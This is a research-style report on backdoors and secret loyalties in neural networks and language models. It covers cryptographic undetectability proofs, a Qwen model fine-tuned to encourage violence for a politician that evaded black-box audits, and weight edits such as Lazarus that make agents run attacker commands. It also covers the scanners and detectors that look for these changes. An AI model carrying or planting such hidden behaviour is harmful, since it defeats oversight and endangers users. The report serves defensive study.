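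The black-box result applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. An inspector without the key can't produce one, and so has no practical way to find an input that the altered and unaltered models treat differently. Sending more queries doesn't help, as it eventually would with an ordinary rare trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Secure digital signatures require them.

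An inspector who reads the weights might notice the mechanism that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The inspector would then know something was wrong but could not make the model misbehave.

The white-box results are stronger but cover only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of calculation between input and output. Training starts by drawing random numbers. The company rigs that draw but otherwise runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Even if the bank has the data, all the weights and the supposedly random numbers, it can't tell that anything is wrong.

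For networks built from cosine functions, telling the rigged numbers from random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in very many dimensions. For networks built from ReLUs, functions that turn negative numbers into zero, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a large random network.

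Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons data cannot get this kind of protection. The paper considers attackers who work through labels, the answers attached to training examples. Their examples teach the model a rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If the training process can learn this rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by repeating the process. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, and the poisoning fails.

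Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, but when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

IAPS ranks poisoning as harder to detect than most other tampering, but on Kaneko's measure poisoning is the route that cannot be perfectly hidden. The two claims are about different tasks, because Kaneko's defender already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an incident, and is trying to work out the rule behind them, while an inspector who suspects nothing has no such examples.

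### Deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. The proof requires that the first layer compress the input using fixed random numbers, that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a quite different one that the model treats as almost identical. A trainer could use this to get a false match from a system meant to tell things apart.

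An inspector with unlimited computing power could detect the 2022 white-box backdoors but not this one. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the statistical distance between unaltered and altered models is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring some slowly growing factors. If that distance is 1 per cent and an inspector receives a model that is equally likely to be unaltered or altered, no test could give the right answer more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

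Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 cosine backdoor, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. The backdoor is well hidden, but it gives its owner no special power over the model, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the owner's do. The 2026 construction gives its owner that power, provided that certain lattice problems are hard.

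### The assumptions after autumn 2026

In the 2022 proofs, "undetectable" means that detecting the change would require solving a problem that experts believe to be hard. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several such problems. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues had written that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. That expectation now looks less safe, although the assumptions behind the proofs have held so far.

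In October, AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The backdoor proofs are unaffected because they require only that no polynomial-time test exists. A proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, would rule out one-way functions, but that question remains open.

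*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) explores what the October result might mean for lattices. ChatGPT wrote the derivation under Smart's prompting. If a theorem from the new work holds, the derivation gives a subexponential-time attack on some lattice-based problems, but the attack would beat existing methods only on astronomically large problems.

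On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that two important structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. However, Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

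The white-box proof for cosine networks depends on arbitrary lattices, which need not have any such structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. The assessment was written by cryptographers who saw the results early. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for those systems.

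Anthropic and OpenAI then announced on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a news article from anoni.net, the companies did not name the algorithms. One cryptographer inferred from government advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. The security company Bitsight read the same advice as a checklist for taking inventory. Even if the cryptographer is right, the black-box proof would still hold, because it requires only one secure signature scheme and the attacker can choose which. But a backdoor already built on a broken scheme would lose its protection.

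None of these results solves the planted clique problem quickly. The hiding in the 2026 construction is safer still, because it doesn't depend on a cryptographic assumption. If the lattice assumption failed, other people might find the inputs that the trainer's key provides, but they still couldn't tell which models someone had altered.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the bank can't tell by inspection whether the model has a backdoor, it could try to make any backdoor useless. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to do this in 2022. The bank could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers the algorithm used. Such a proof would also be little help to a bank that relies on the company's expertise to choose the algorithm.

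The bank could instead train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. But the researchers showed that anyone can rebuild a network so that the usual kind of further training leaves it unchanged, although a bank that noticed this would have good reason to be suspicious. The bank could also add random noise to each application and average the model's answers, which defeats backdoors that rely on small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

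In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed a more general approach, which they compare to handwashing because soap removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gets a random 15 per cent of questions wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. The *u* cancels, leaving *x* + *y*. Because each of the three questions is effectively random, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when asked directly. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common answer is right about 99 per cent of the time.

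The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues extends this idea to models whose correct answers lie close to certain mathematical functions, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The defence only needs to query the model and assumes nothing about how the attacker built it, but the task must have the right structure. A user can't disguise a request for a legal summary by adding a random number to it and subtracting the number afterwards, and nobody has shown an equivalent for writing or programming. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

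### Insiders and governments

The argument about people mostly concerns secret loyalties, which serve one actor across many situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that actor the principal and names hostile states and AI company executives as examples. Forethought researchers argued in 2025 that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions could help a small group seize power. Lamerton and Roger (2026) take up that concern in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a study from Formation Research. They add that the incentive to create such loyalties grows as governments and developers use AI for national security, policy and building new models.

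A senior executive or technical lead at an AI company can order a training run, use versions of a model that lack safety training, and excuse a project from the usual checks. An outsider would have to break in to do any of this. A government might recruit or place someone inside the company, and is much better able than a criminal gang to wait years for a result. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer junior staff will be able to notice something odd, while the people who direct the work will remain.

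Insiders can also make a change look authorised. An executive might describe a new round of fine-tuning as a routine update or as work for a confidential customer. Engineers would then sign the new weights and record their hash. These records would be accurate and good evidence of who approved the model, but they couldn't show whether the stated reason was the real one. Requiring several people to approve each change and making training repeatable would help, unless the people involved answer to the same executive.

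The argument rests on opportunity and motive, with little evidence from real cases. The position paper's closest example is xAI's Grok 4, which systematically consulted the views of Elon Musk, who controls xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. The case shows that a model in public use can defer to its owner, but outsiders noticed the behaviour, and there is no public evidence that anyone planted it.

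An insider also has to make a planted loyalty survive each round of further training, because companies keep updating frontier models after release.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers have trained hidden behaviour into language models to test whether auditors can find it. These experiments generally plant the behaviour through training data, so the method of attack is data poisoning. They are still relevant here because an auditor examining a finished model faces the same problem however the behaviour got there.

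Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024, is the best-known early study. Hubinger and colleagues put backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to resist them, sometimes hid a backdoor instead of removing it.

Lamerton and Roger describe later work that is more encouraging for inspectors who have the weights. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected models like those in the Anthropic study with linear probes, simple formulas that classify the numbers a network produces internally as it processes text. Nobody yet knows whether probes would work on models trained to be deceptive under adversarial pressure. In a blind test by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover them. Methods that analysed the models'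 internals could recover the objectives, but under realistic conditions asking the model about its objective never worked.

In their own experiment, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to be loyal to a certain politician. They used three sizes of the model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user showed extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. In all other conversations, it was supposed to remain a normal, helpful assistant.

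The training largely worked. In new conversations that met the condition, models of all three sizes showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it in no more than 2.5 per cent of conversations that lacked the condition, and in no more than 1 per cent of those that involved a different politician. On ordinary chats, their predictions barely differed from those of the original models.

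The researchers then audited the models without looking at the weights. They used five techniques with prepared prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of its private reasoning
- removing the usual chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well

They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. They repeated the audits with five levels of prior knowledge.

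| Level | What the auditor knows | Result for the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | No detection |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | No detection |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | No detection |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's identity | Best prepared technique detected it in 10%, 17% and 13% of answers |
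| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of Petri conversations |

Each prepared technique produced only 30 answers per model at each level, so finding nothing in them is consistent with a true detection rate of nearly 10 per cent. But at each of the first three levels, the techniques together found nothing in 450 answers from the three models, which makes a high overall rate very unlikely.

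The results at level 5 are hard to interpret. The original 1.5B model, which had no planted loyalty, appeared loyal in 70 per cent of its Petri conversations, more often than the altered version did. If an auditor describes an extreme situation in enough detail, a weak model may go along with it whoever benefits, so a fair test needs a comparison. When the researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with prepared prompts, they detected loyalty to the intended politician in 18 per cent of answers and to four other politicians in 4 to 8 per cent.

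*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes an opportunity for defenders here, because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An auditor could list the most plausible principals and test each one. In the Qwen experiment, knowing the politician helped, but knowing only the condition did not. Most answers still revealed nothing at level 4, however, and an auditor who also wanted to test possible conditions would have far more work. With 25 principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, the audit would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical. A large company could probably afford 20,000 automated conversations, but it could not be sure that the right condition was among the 40.

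Inspecting the training data worked much better. The researchers gave an AI monitor random samples of 100 conversations from mixtures of harmful and ordinary data. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven that the monitor rated most worrying came from the harmful set. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the top three did. These numbers are small, but one clear example could be enough to start an investigation. However, an insider who controls training could hide the data from auditors, and one who alters weights directly may have no such data to hide. The black-box results are therefore a better guide to the danger from insiders than the data monitor's results.

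### Objections from practice

The strong white-box proofs do not cover language models as companies train them today. In the 2022 and 2026 constructions, the rigged random numbers remain in the finished network. A language model also starts from random numbers, but months of training change them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box backdoor planted at the start could survive that training.

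In 2024, Bogdanov and colleagues described another construction, which does extend to language models. It relies on a program-scrambling technique that is far too inefficient for practical use. The proof also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs, so any ordinary model would look different from both the honest and the altered ones.

The black-box backdoor in these proofs stays hidden because its trigger never turns up by accident. A model that uses its own judgement to act on a secret loyalty in ordinary conversations lacks that protection, because someone could notice any of those acts. An attacker could put the loyalty behind a secret key, but it would then be idle until someone supplied the key. The broader the loyalty, the less the proofs support the claim that nobody could find it. It may still be hard to find in practice, as the Qwen audits suggest.

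Another objection is that models may be too weak to carry a sophisticated loyalty. The Qwen experiment partly supports this. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 per cent. The loyalty appeared less reliably when Petri ran the conversations. The models had also learned only one kind of response to one kind of situation, which is much simpler than deciding when to help a principal and when to hide the loyalty. However, Qwen-2.5 dates from 2024, and the largest version tested had 32 billion weights. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the experiment is poor evidence about what they could conceal.

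Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, so their results don't show what an inspector with access to the weights could achieve. They suggest trying linear probes and other analyses of the models' internals next, since these have already succeeded on simpler backdoors.

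## Do changes to weights or architecture leave traces?

An inspector who has a model's files can examine every weight, which Lamerton and Roger's auditors did not do. Pruning and noising change so much of a model that a count of zeros or a rise in the loss reveals them. But since 2021 researchers have planted backdoors with much smaller edits, and two studies from November 2026 suggest that such edits are getting easier to make. An inspector's chance of noticing one depends mostly on having a trusted copy to compare the model with.

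### How a few weights can change one behaviour

Many of a language model's weights belong to units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the signal passing through the network and, when active, adds something to that signal. Leaving out some details, a layer of *n* neurons adds

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

where each *a* is a neuron's activity on the current input and each *v* is what the neuron adds per unit of activity. If a neuron's activity is zero, its *v* makes no difference to the answer.

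Large models contain many neurons that barely activate on ordinary text. If such a neuron came to respond only to a trigger, the model's answers would change only on inputs containing that trigger. A trigger that appears in one input in a million and raises the loss on that input by 10 would raise the average loss by just 0.00001. Noise in the weights raises the average loss far more because it disturbs neurons that the model uses for every input.

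In practice, an edit can reduce accuracy on other inputs, because few neurons are completely inactive and ordinary text may partly match the pattern that activates an edited one. If the loss is large, ordinary tests will reveal that something is wrong with the model.

### From image classifiers to language models

Early research on backdoors relied almost entirely on poisoning the training data or the training code. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed that an attacker could instead alter the weights of a trained image classifier directly, without further training or needing the training data. Their backdoors worked on at least 96 per cent of images containing the trigger and reduced accuracy by roughly 3 per cent at most. They argued that no complete defence would ever exist, because an attacker who knows a defence can adapt to it.

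However, such edits may not survive further training. Hong and colleagues designed theirs to do so. But in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues planted a handcrafted backdoor in a classifier of German road signs and then fine-tuned the model on Belgian ones. A single pass through the new data removed the backdoor.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security directly edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 6 billion weights, to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used a published method for correcting facts, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done.

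Huynh and Hardouin concluded that testing can hardly detect such edits, because the altered model's accuracy on one benchmark, ToxiGen, differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence, since ToxiGen is about toxic language and would not be expected to reveal an error about the moon. The false fact also had no trigger, so anyone who asked the question would have seen it. Mithril had a commercial interest in the conclusion, as it was developing a product to prove where models come from.

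Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, used the same kind of editing to insert backdoors. In effect, they taught the model a false fact linking the trigger to the attacker's answer. They reported success rates of up to 100 per cent from 15 examples and about two minutes of computing, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. For comparison, they fine-tuned an older model, GPT2-XL, on poisoned data, which also worked given enough examples but lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task by 25 to 29 per cent. Ordinary testing would probably reveal a drop that large, so in this case the direct edit was harder to notice than the poisoning.

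### Language models that edit other models

All these methods required someone who understood how networks store information. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested whether a general-purpose language model could supply that knowledge. They used five models as editors, giving each one the weights of a target network and a plain-language description of the backdoor to add. The editors had no examples of the task and got no feedback on the result. They also could not run the target network or calculate how changing its weights would affect its errors.

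The three targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, with about 235,000 weights; ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million; and a version of Qwen2.5 that sorts news articles, with about 494 million. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Editor | Digits | Images | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.6%; 95.0% | 1.3%; 92.0% | 0.9%; 94.8% |
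| GPT-6 Astra | 100%; 95.0% | 100%; 90.5% | 100%; 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100%; 95.0% | 100%; 83.5% | 0.9%; 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100%; 95.0% | 100%; 85.8% | 0.9%; 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100%; 95.0% | 100%; 69.5% | 3.5%; 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100%; 95.0% | 1.3%; 91.6% | 1.0%; 94.8% |

Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. It changed six of the digit reader's weights (less than 0.01 per cent), 0.75 per cent of the image classifier's and 0.02 per cent of Qwen's. The other editors changed between 0.4 and 3.6 per cent of the digit reader's weights.

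Changing fewer weights did not always do less damage. DeepSeek's edit to the image classifier changed only about 0.3 per cent of the weights, fewer than any other successful edit to that target, but it lowered accuracy by more than 22 percentage points, which any routine test would reveal. Tencent's Hy4 changed 2.3 per cent of Qwen's weights and had almost no effect, good or bad.

Wang and colleagues did not record how many requests each editor needed, so the table shows what the editors can do but not how reliably they do it. The target models are also tiny by current standards, and all choose from a short list of categories, which is much simpler than writing text. The study did not test whether anyone could detect the edits. Still, the results suggest that an attacker with access to the weights may no longer need much expertise.

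### Lazarus

The second November study, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), dealt with larger models and a more dangerous use. AI agents run commands on a computer for the user, so a single malicious command may give an attacker control of the machine. The paper describes a method called Lazarus that makes a model issue such a command when a trigger appears in the user's request or in a tool's output. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea autonomously in February 2026. They shared it with security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere before publishing.

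The Lazarus attack rewrites fewer than ten normally dormant neurons. The researchers edited seven in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The altered model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test cases and in none of more than 2,000 ordinary ones. The attack also worked on Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, though less reliably in some settings. In one setting, its success rate on Qwen with six edited neurons was between 51 and 84 per cent, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit.

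The researchers measured these rates on recorded sessions by checking whether the model would predict the command at the right point. They did not let altered agents act freely from start to finish.

The change had little effect on scores on ordinary benchmarks. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, and two altered versions each solved 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. On competition mathematics, single-attempt scores fell by 0 to about 4 percentage points.

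The weights were more revealing. A Lazarus neuron has to stay inactive on ordinary text and then outweigh the rest of the network when the trigger appears, so its weights tend to be unusual compared with its neighbours'. Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of finding such neurons without a reference copy, using 114 altered and 103 unaltered checkpoints.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the checkpoints one at a time, with a limit of two hours each.

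| Auditor | Altered: flagged | Altered: judged clean | Unaltered: flagged | Unaltered: judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

The auditors reached no decision on the remaining checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra almost never flagged an unaltered model as altered, but it also never identified one as unaltered. Opus 5.5 gave clear answers but judged two in five altered models to be unaltered.

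The other method was a statistical detector that used five measurements of the neurons' weights, some of them drawn from studying how language models spotted the edits. It flagged 91.4 per cent of altered checkpoints, with a false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent.

Those percentages come from a small sample. The detector caught 32 of 35 altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unaltered ones. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 77 to 98 per cent for the detection rate and about 2 to 26 per cent for the false-positive rate. All the altered checkpoints were variants of three base models, and the researchers made every one with Lazarus. The detector was therefore trained on edits very similar to those in its test, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would detect a handcrafted backdoor or BadEdit.

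### Searching a million checkpoints

The detector is much less useful for screening a public site than its published rates suggest, even if those rates are exactly right. Suppose a site hosts 1,000,000 checkpoints and attackers have altered 100 of them.

| | Altered | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | about 91 | about 97,000 |
| Passed | about 9 | about 903,000 |

The detector finds nearly all the altered models, but only about one flag in 1,060 is correct. The trouble is that altered models are so rare. If *p* is the share of models that attackers have altered, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged model really is altered is

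*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example *p* is 0.0001, and the result is about 0.09 per cent. The detector is far more useful to a company that already has reason to suspect tampering. If the company has found an intruder on its servers and estimates a 10 per cent chance that a certain checkpoint was altered, a flag raises that chance to about 51 per cent.

The site could send every flagged model to GPT-6 Astra for a second check. At the rates in the Lazarus study, this would cut the false alarms from 97,000 to about 940 and still flag about 67 of the altered models. But the calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, which nobody has shown, and the audits could take up to 194,000 hours of running time.

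A trusted copy of the original model removes most of this difficulty. If a publisher says that a file is an exact copy, the inspector can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the claim is true, the difference is zero everywhere, so there are essentially no false alarms however rare tampering is. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* says of Lazarus that a comparison with the original reveals even the smallest alteration.

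Many files on public sites differ from their originals for legitimate reasons, because they have been fine-tuned, merged or quantized. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing these with their declared base model too, because fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, whereas the researchers' own edits change a few groups of weights a lot. Wang and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Full fine-tuning on clean news articles changed over 99.99 per cent of Qwen's weights, and GPT-6 Astra's edit to the resulting model changed 0.02 per cent.

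In their figures, fine-tuning on poisoned articles changed 99.84 per cent of the weights, much as clean training does. Counting changed weights can therefore distinguish editing from training, but not poisoned training from clean training. This supports IAPS's view that poisoning is harder to recognise than editing. A small, concentrated change is also not necessarily malicious. Wang and colleagues cite recent demonstrations in which language models repaired faults in other networks by changing very few weights. If developers adopt that practice, an edit will no longer be suspicious in itself, and inspectors will have to work out what each one does.

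### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner from February 2026 also works without a reference copy, but it runs the model and tries to recover the trigger rather than looking for odd weights. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) based it on differences they had observed between backdoored and clean models, which Microsoft groups into three signatures.

One trace is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the others. In a backdoored model, the parts of a trigger interact mainly with one another and little with the rest of the prompt, which appears as two separate triangles on a chart of the attention. The trigger also makes the output more predictable by reducing the number of likely answers.

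Memorised training data can also reveal a backdoor. Language models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on, and backdoored models were especially prone to reproducing the poisoned examples. When prompted with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, they often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

The remaining signature is that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor too. In the smallest model, one fragment of a five-fragment trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An inspector can therefore find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

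The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model and looks for strings that recur. It scores these strings by their effect on attention and output, then tests whether any of the ten best changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that always produced the same response, and five of the six that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms. But a scanner with a false-positive rate of 20 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models, so the result doesn't show that the scanner could screen a large site.

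The scanner works best on fixed responses, and Microsoft lists other limits. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through a supplier's service. It may miss some kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they focused on fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context.

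The scanner has a more basic limit when someone edits weights directly. The researchers assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A model whose weights someone edited by hand may never have been trained on such examples, so it would have none to reproduce and the scanner's search would have little to start from. Bullwinkel and Severi also worked on Lazarus, which they and their colleagues tried to detect by measuring weights instead.

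Even a poisoned model does not always leak its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about a fictional series. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This suggests that triggers based on style or subject are much harder to recover than fixed phrases, although the test did not cover the complete scanner.

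Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, doubt that searching for backdoors without a particular target can work. They expect such a search to raise many false alarms, because models contain countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt asks for it. They trained a few hundred poisoned models and assumed the defender already knew what the attacker wanted. Even then, their best method recovered the planted trigger only 42 per cent of the time, and two others never did.

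It was easy to see that something was wrong with the models, though. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, their scores ranged from 7.5 percentage points below clean fine-tuning to 10 points above it. Low-effort poisoning can thus leave broader side effects than a careful edit.

### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also change a network's architecture without changing its weights. In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues did this to image classifiers by adding a path that bypassed the trainable layers and carried the original image to a later part of the network. The path had almost no effect on how the network processed ordinary images, but it overwhelmed the normal signal when the trigger appeared.

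Retraining cannot easily remove such a backdoor, because the route contains no learned weights. The researchers retrained their altered models from scratch on a different set of images. Backdoors from poisoned data and handcrafted weights disappeared, but the architectural backdoor survived, and with the trigger present the model did no better than random guessing. With this version, however, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave.

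The backdoor is durable because it relies on a direct connection from input to output that training cannot alter. An inspector can find that connection by reading the model's structure, without a reference copy or a search for the trigger. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has such a connection. The same kind of inspection might expose the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

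However, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cite a user study in which only 37 per cent of reviewers noticed the added component. They warn that inspection gets harder when an attacker spreads the mechanism across several layers, or when software has designed the network and its structure is already irregular. A compromised conversion tool could also add the mechanism after the review.

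Most users of language models have a simpler protection against altered architectures. Popular models share a few standard architectures, so users can load downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the standard code, which won't contain an attacker's changes to the architecture. This protection fails if they run the code or the packaged network that came with the download.

The possible harm has also grown. Companies that serve language models usually process several users' requests together to save computing power. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that break the separation between those requests, letting an attacker read or control another user's answers. An attacker could not do this by editing a few weights to make the model produce a fixed command.

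Nobody knows how common architectural backdoors are. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had examined about 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised 352,000 warnings of all kinds. Some of the warnings were about structures that looked like architectural backdoors, but these may be false alarms, since no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

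### How much of the claim survives

IAPS claims that most tampering other than poisoning is fairly easy to detect, and this holds up well for a developer with good records. Lazarus changes the file, so a company that compares its running model with a trusted hash would catch it at once, even if the altered model performs well. An insider could escape this check by editing the weights before anyone computes the hash, and any attacker would escape it if the company never runs it.

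Someone who has only the suspect file cannot reliably detect targeted edits, because these may hardly change the loss and benchmark scores that expose noise. The Lazarus detector can recognise patterns left by such edits, but so far only for one editing method, and it raises far too many false alarms to search a large site. Architectural changes are easier to detect because an inspector can find them by reading the model's structure, but only if the inspector knows what to look for.

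These results don't settle whether edits are easier to find than poisoning when no reference copy exists. The Lazarus detector found 91 per cent of altered models and Microsoft's scanner found 88 per cent of simple poisoned ones, but the figures can't be compared because the researchers used different models, backdoors and standards of success.

A fair test would plant the same behaviours in the same models by both routes. Separate teams would make the edits with several methods, including some that the detectors' builders had never seen. Inspectors would examine each model first with no reference copy, then with its declared base model, and finally with the full training record.

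The test would also need far more clean models, including legitimate fine-tunes, conversions and repairs, than any study has used. In the example of a million checkpoints, half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about 0.009 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector is that accurate, researchers would have to run it on about 33,000 clean models with no false alarms. The Lazarus detector was tested on 31 clean models, and Microsoft's scanner on 13.

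## Tampering with fine-tuning without poisoning its data

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its downloaded model on 5,000 examples of good customer service, and its staff read and approve every one. The result also depends on the model the bank starts from, the code that adjusts the weights, and the order in which the code presents the examples. If the bank uses reinforcement learning, the result also depends on whatever scores the model's answers. An attacker who controls any of these can change the finished model without altering the approved examples.

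| Part | What altering it could do | Who could reach it | What record it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Carry a backdoor into everything built on it | Its publisher, or an intruder in the company's storage | A changed hash, if a trusted one exists |
| Training code and loss | Teach a hidden second task, or stop the model learning | Engineers, and maintainers of outside packages | A change in the code's history |
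| Order of examples | Slow learning, or push the model towards one behaviour | Anyone who controls the data-loading code or its random numbers | An order that doesn't match the logged random seed |
| Reward model or grader | Reinforce answers the attacker prefers | Research staff, and suppliers of graders | Scores that a trusted copy doesn't reproduce |
| Document describing desired behaviour | Shift the scoring of many topics at once | The few people allowed to edit it | A readable change in its history |
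| Adapter | Change how an intact base model behaves | Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site | An extra file with its own hash |

These records exist only if someone keeps them where the attacker can't rewrite them. A bank that fine-tunes through a supplier's service usually sees none of them, because it only uploads its examples and gets back access to the fine-tuned model.

### Compromised training code

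Training code adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so anyone who changes how the code calculates the loss changes what the model learns.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by altering the code that computes a model's loss. They called the attack blind because the attacker contributes code to a training library but never sees the victim's data, watches the training or receives the finished model. During training, the altered code created inputs containing the trigger in memory and trained the model on the hidden task alongside the intended one. In one experiment, a model meant to count the people in a photograph identified them instead when the trigger was present. In another, a classifier of film reviews rated any review that mentioned a certain director as positive,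 so a reviewer could set off the backdoor unknowingly.

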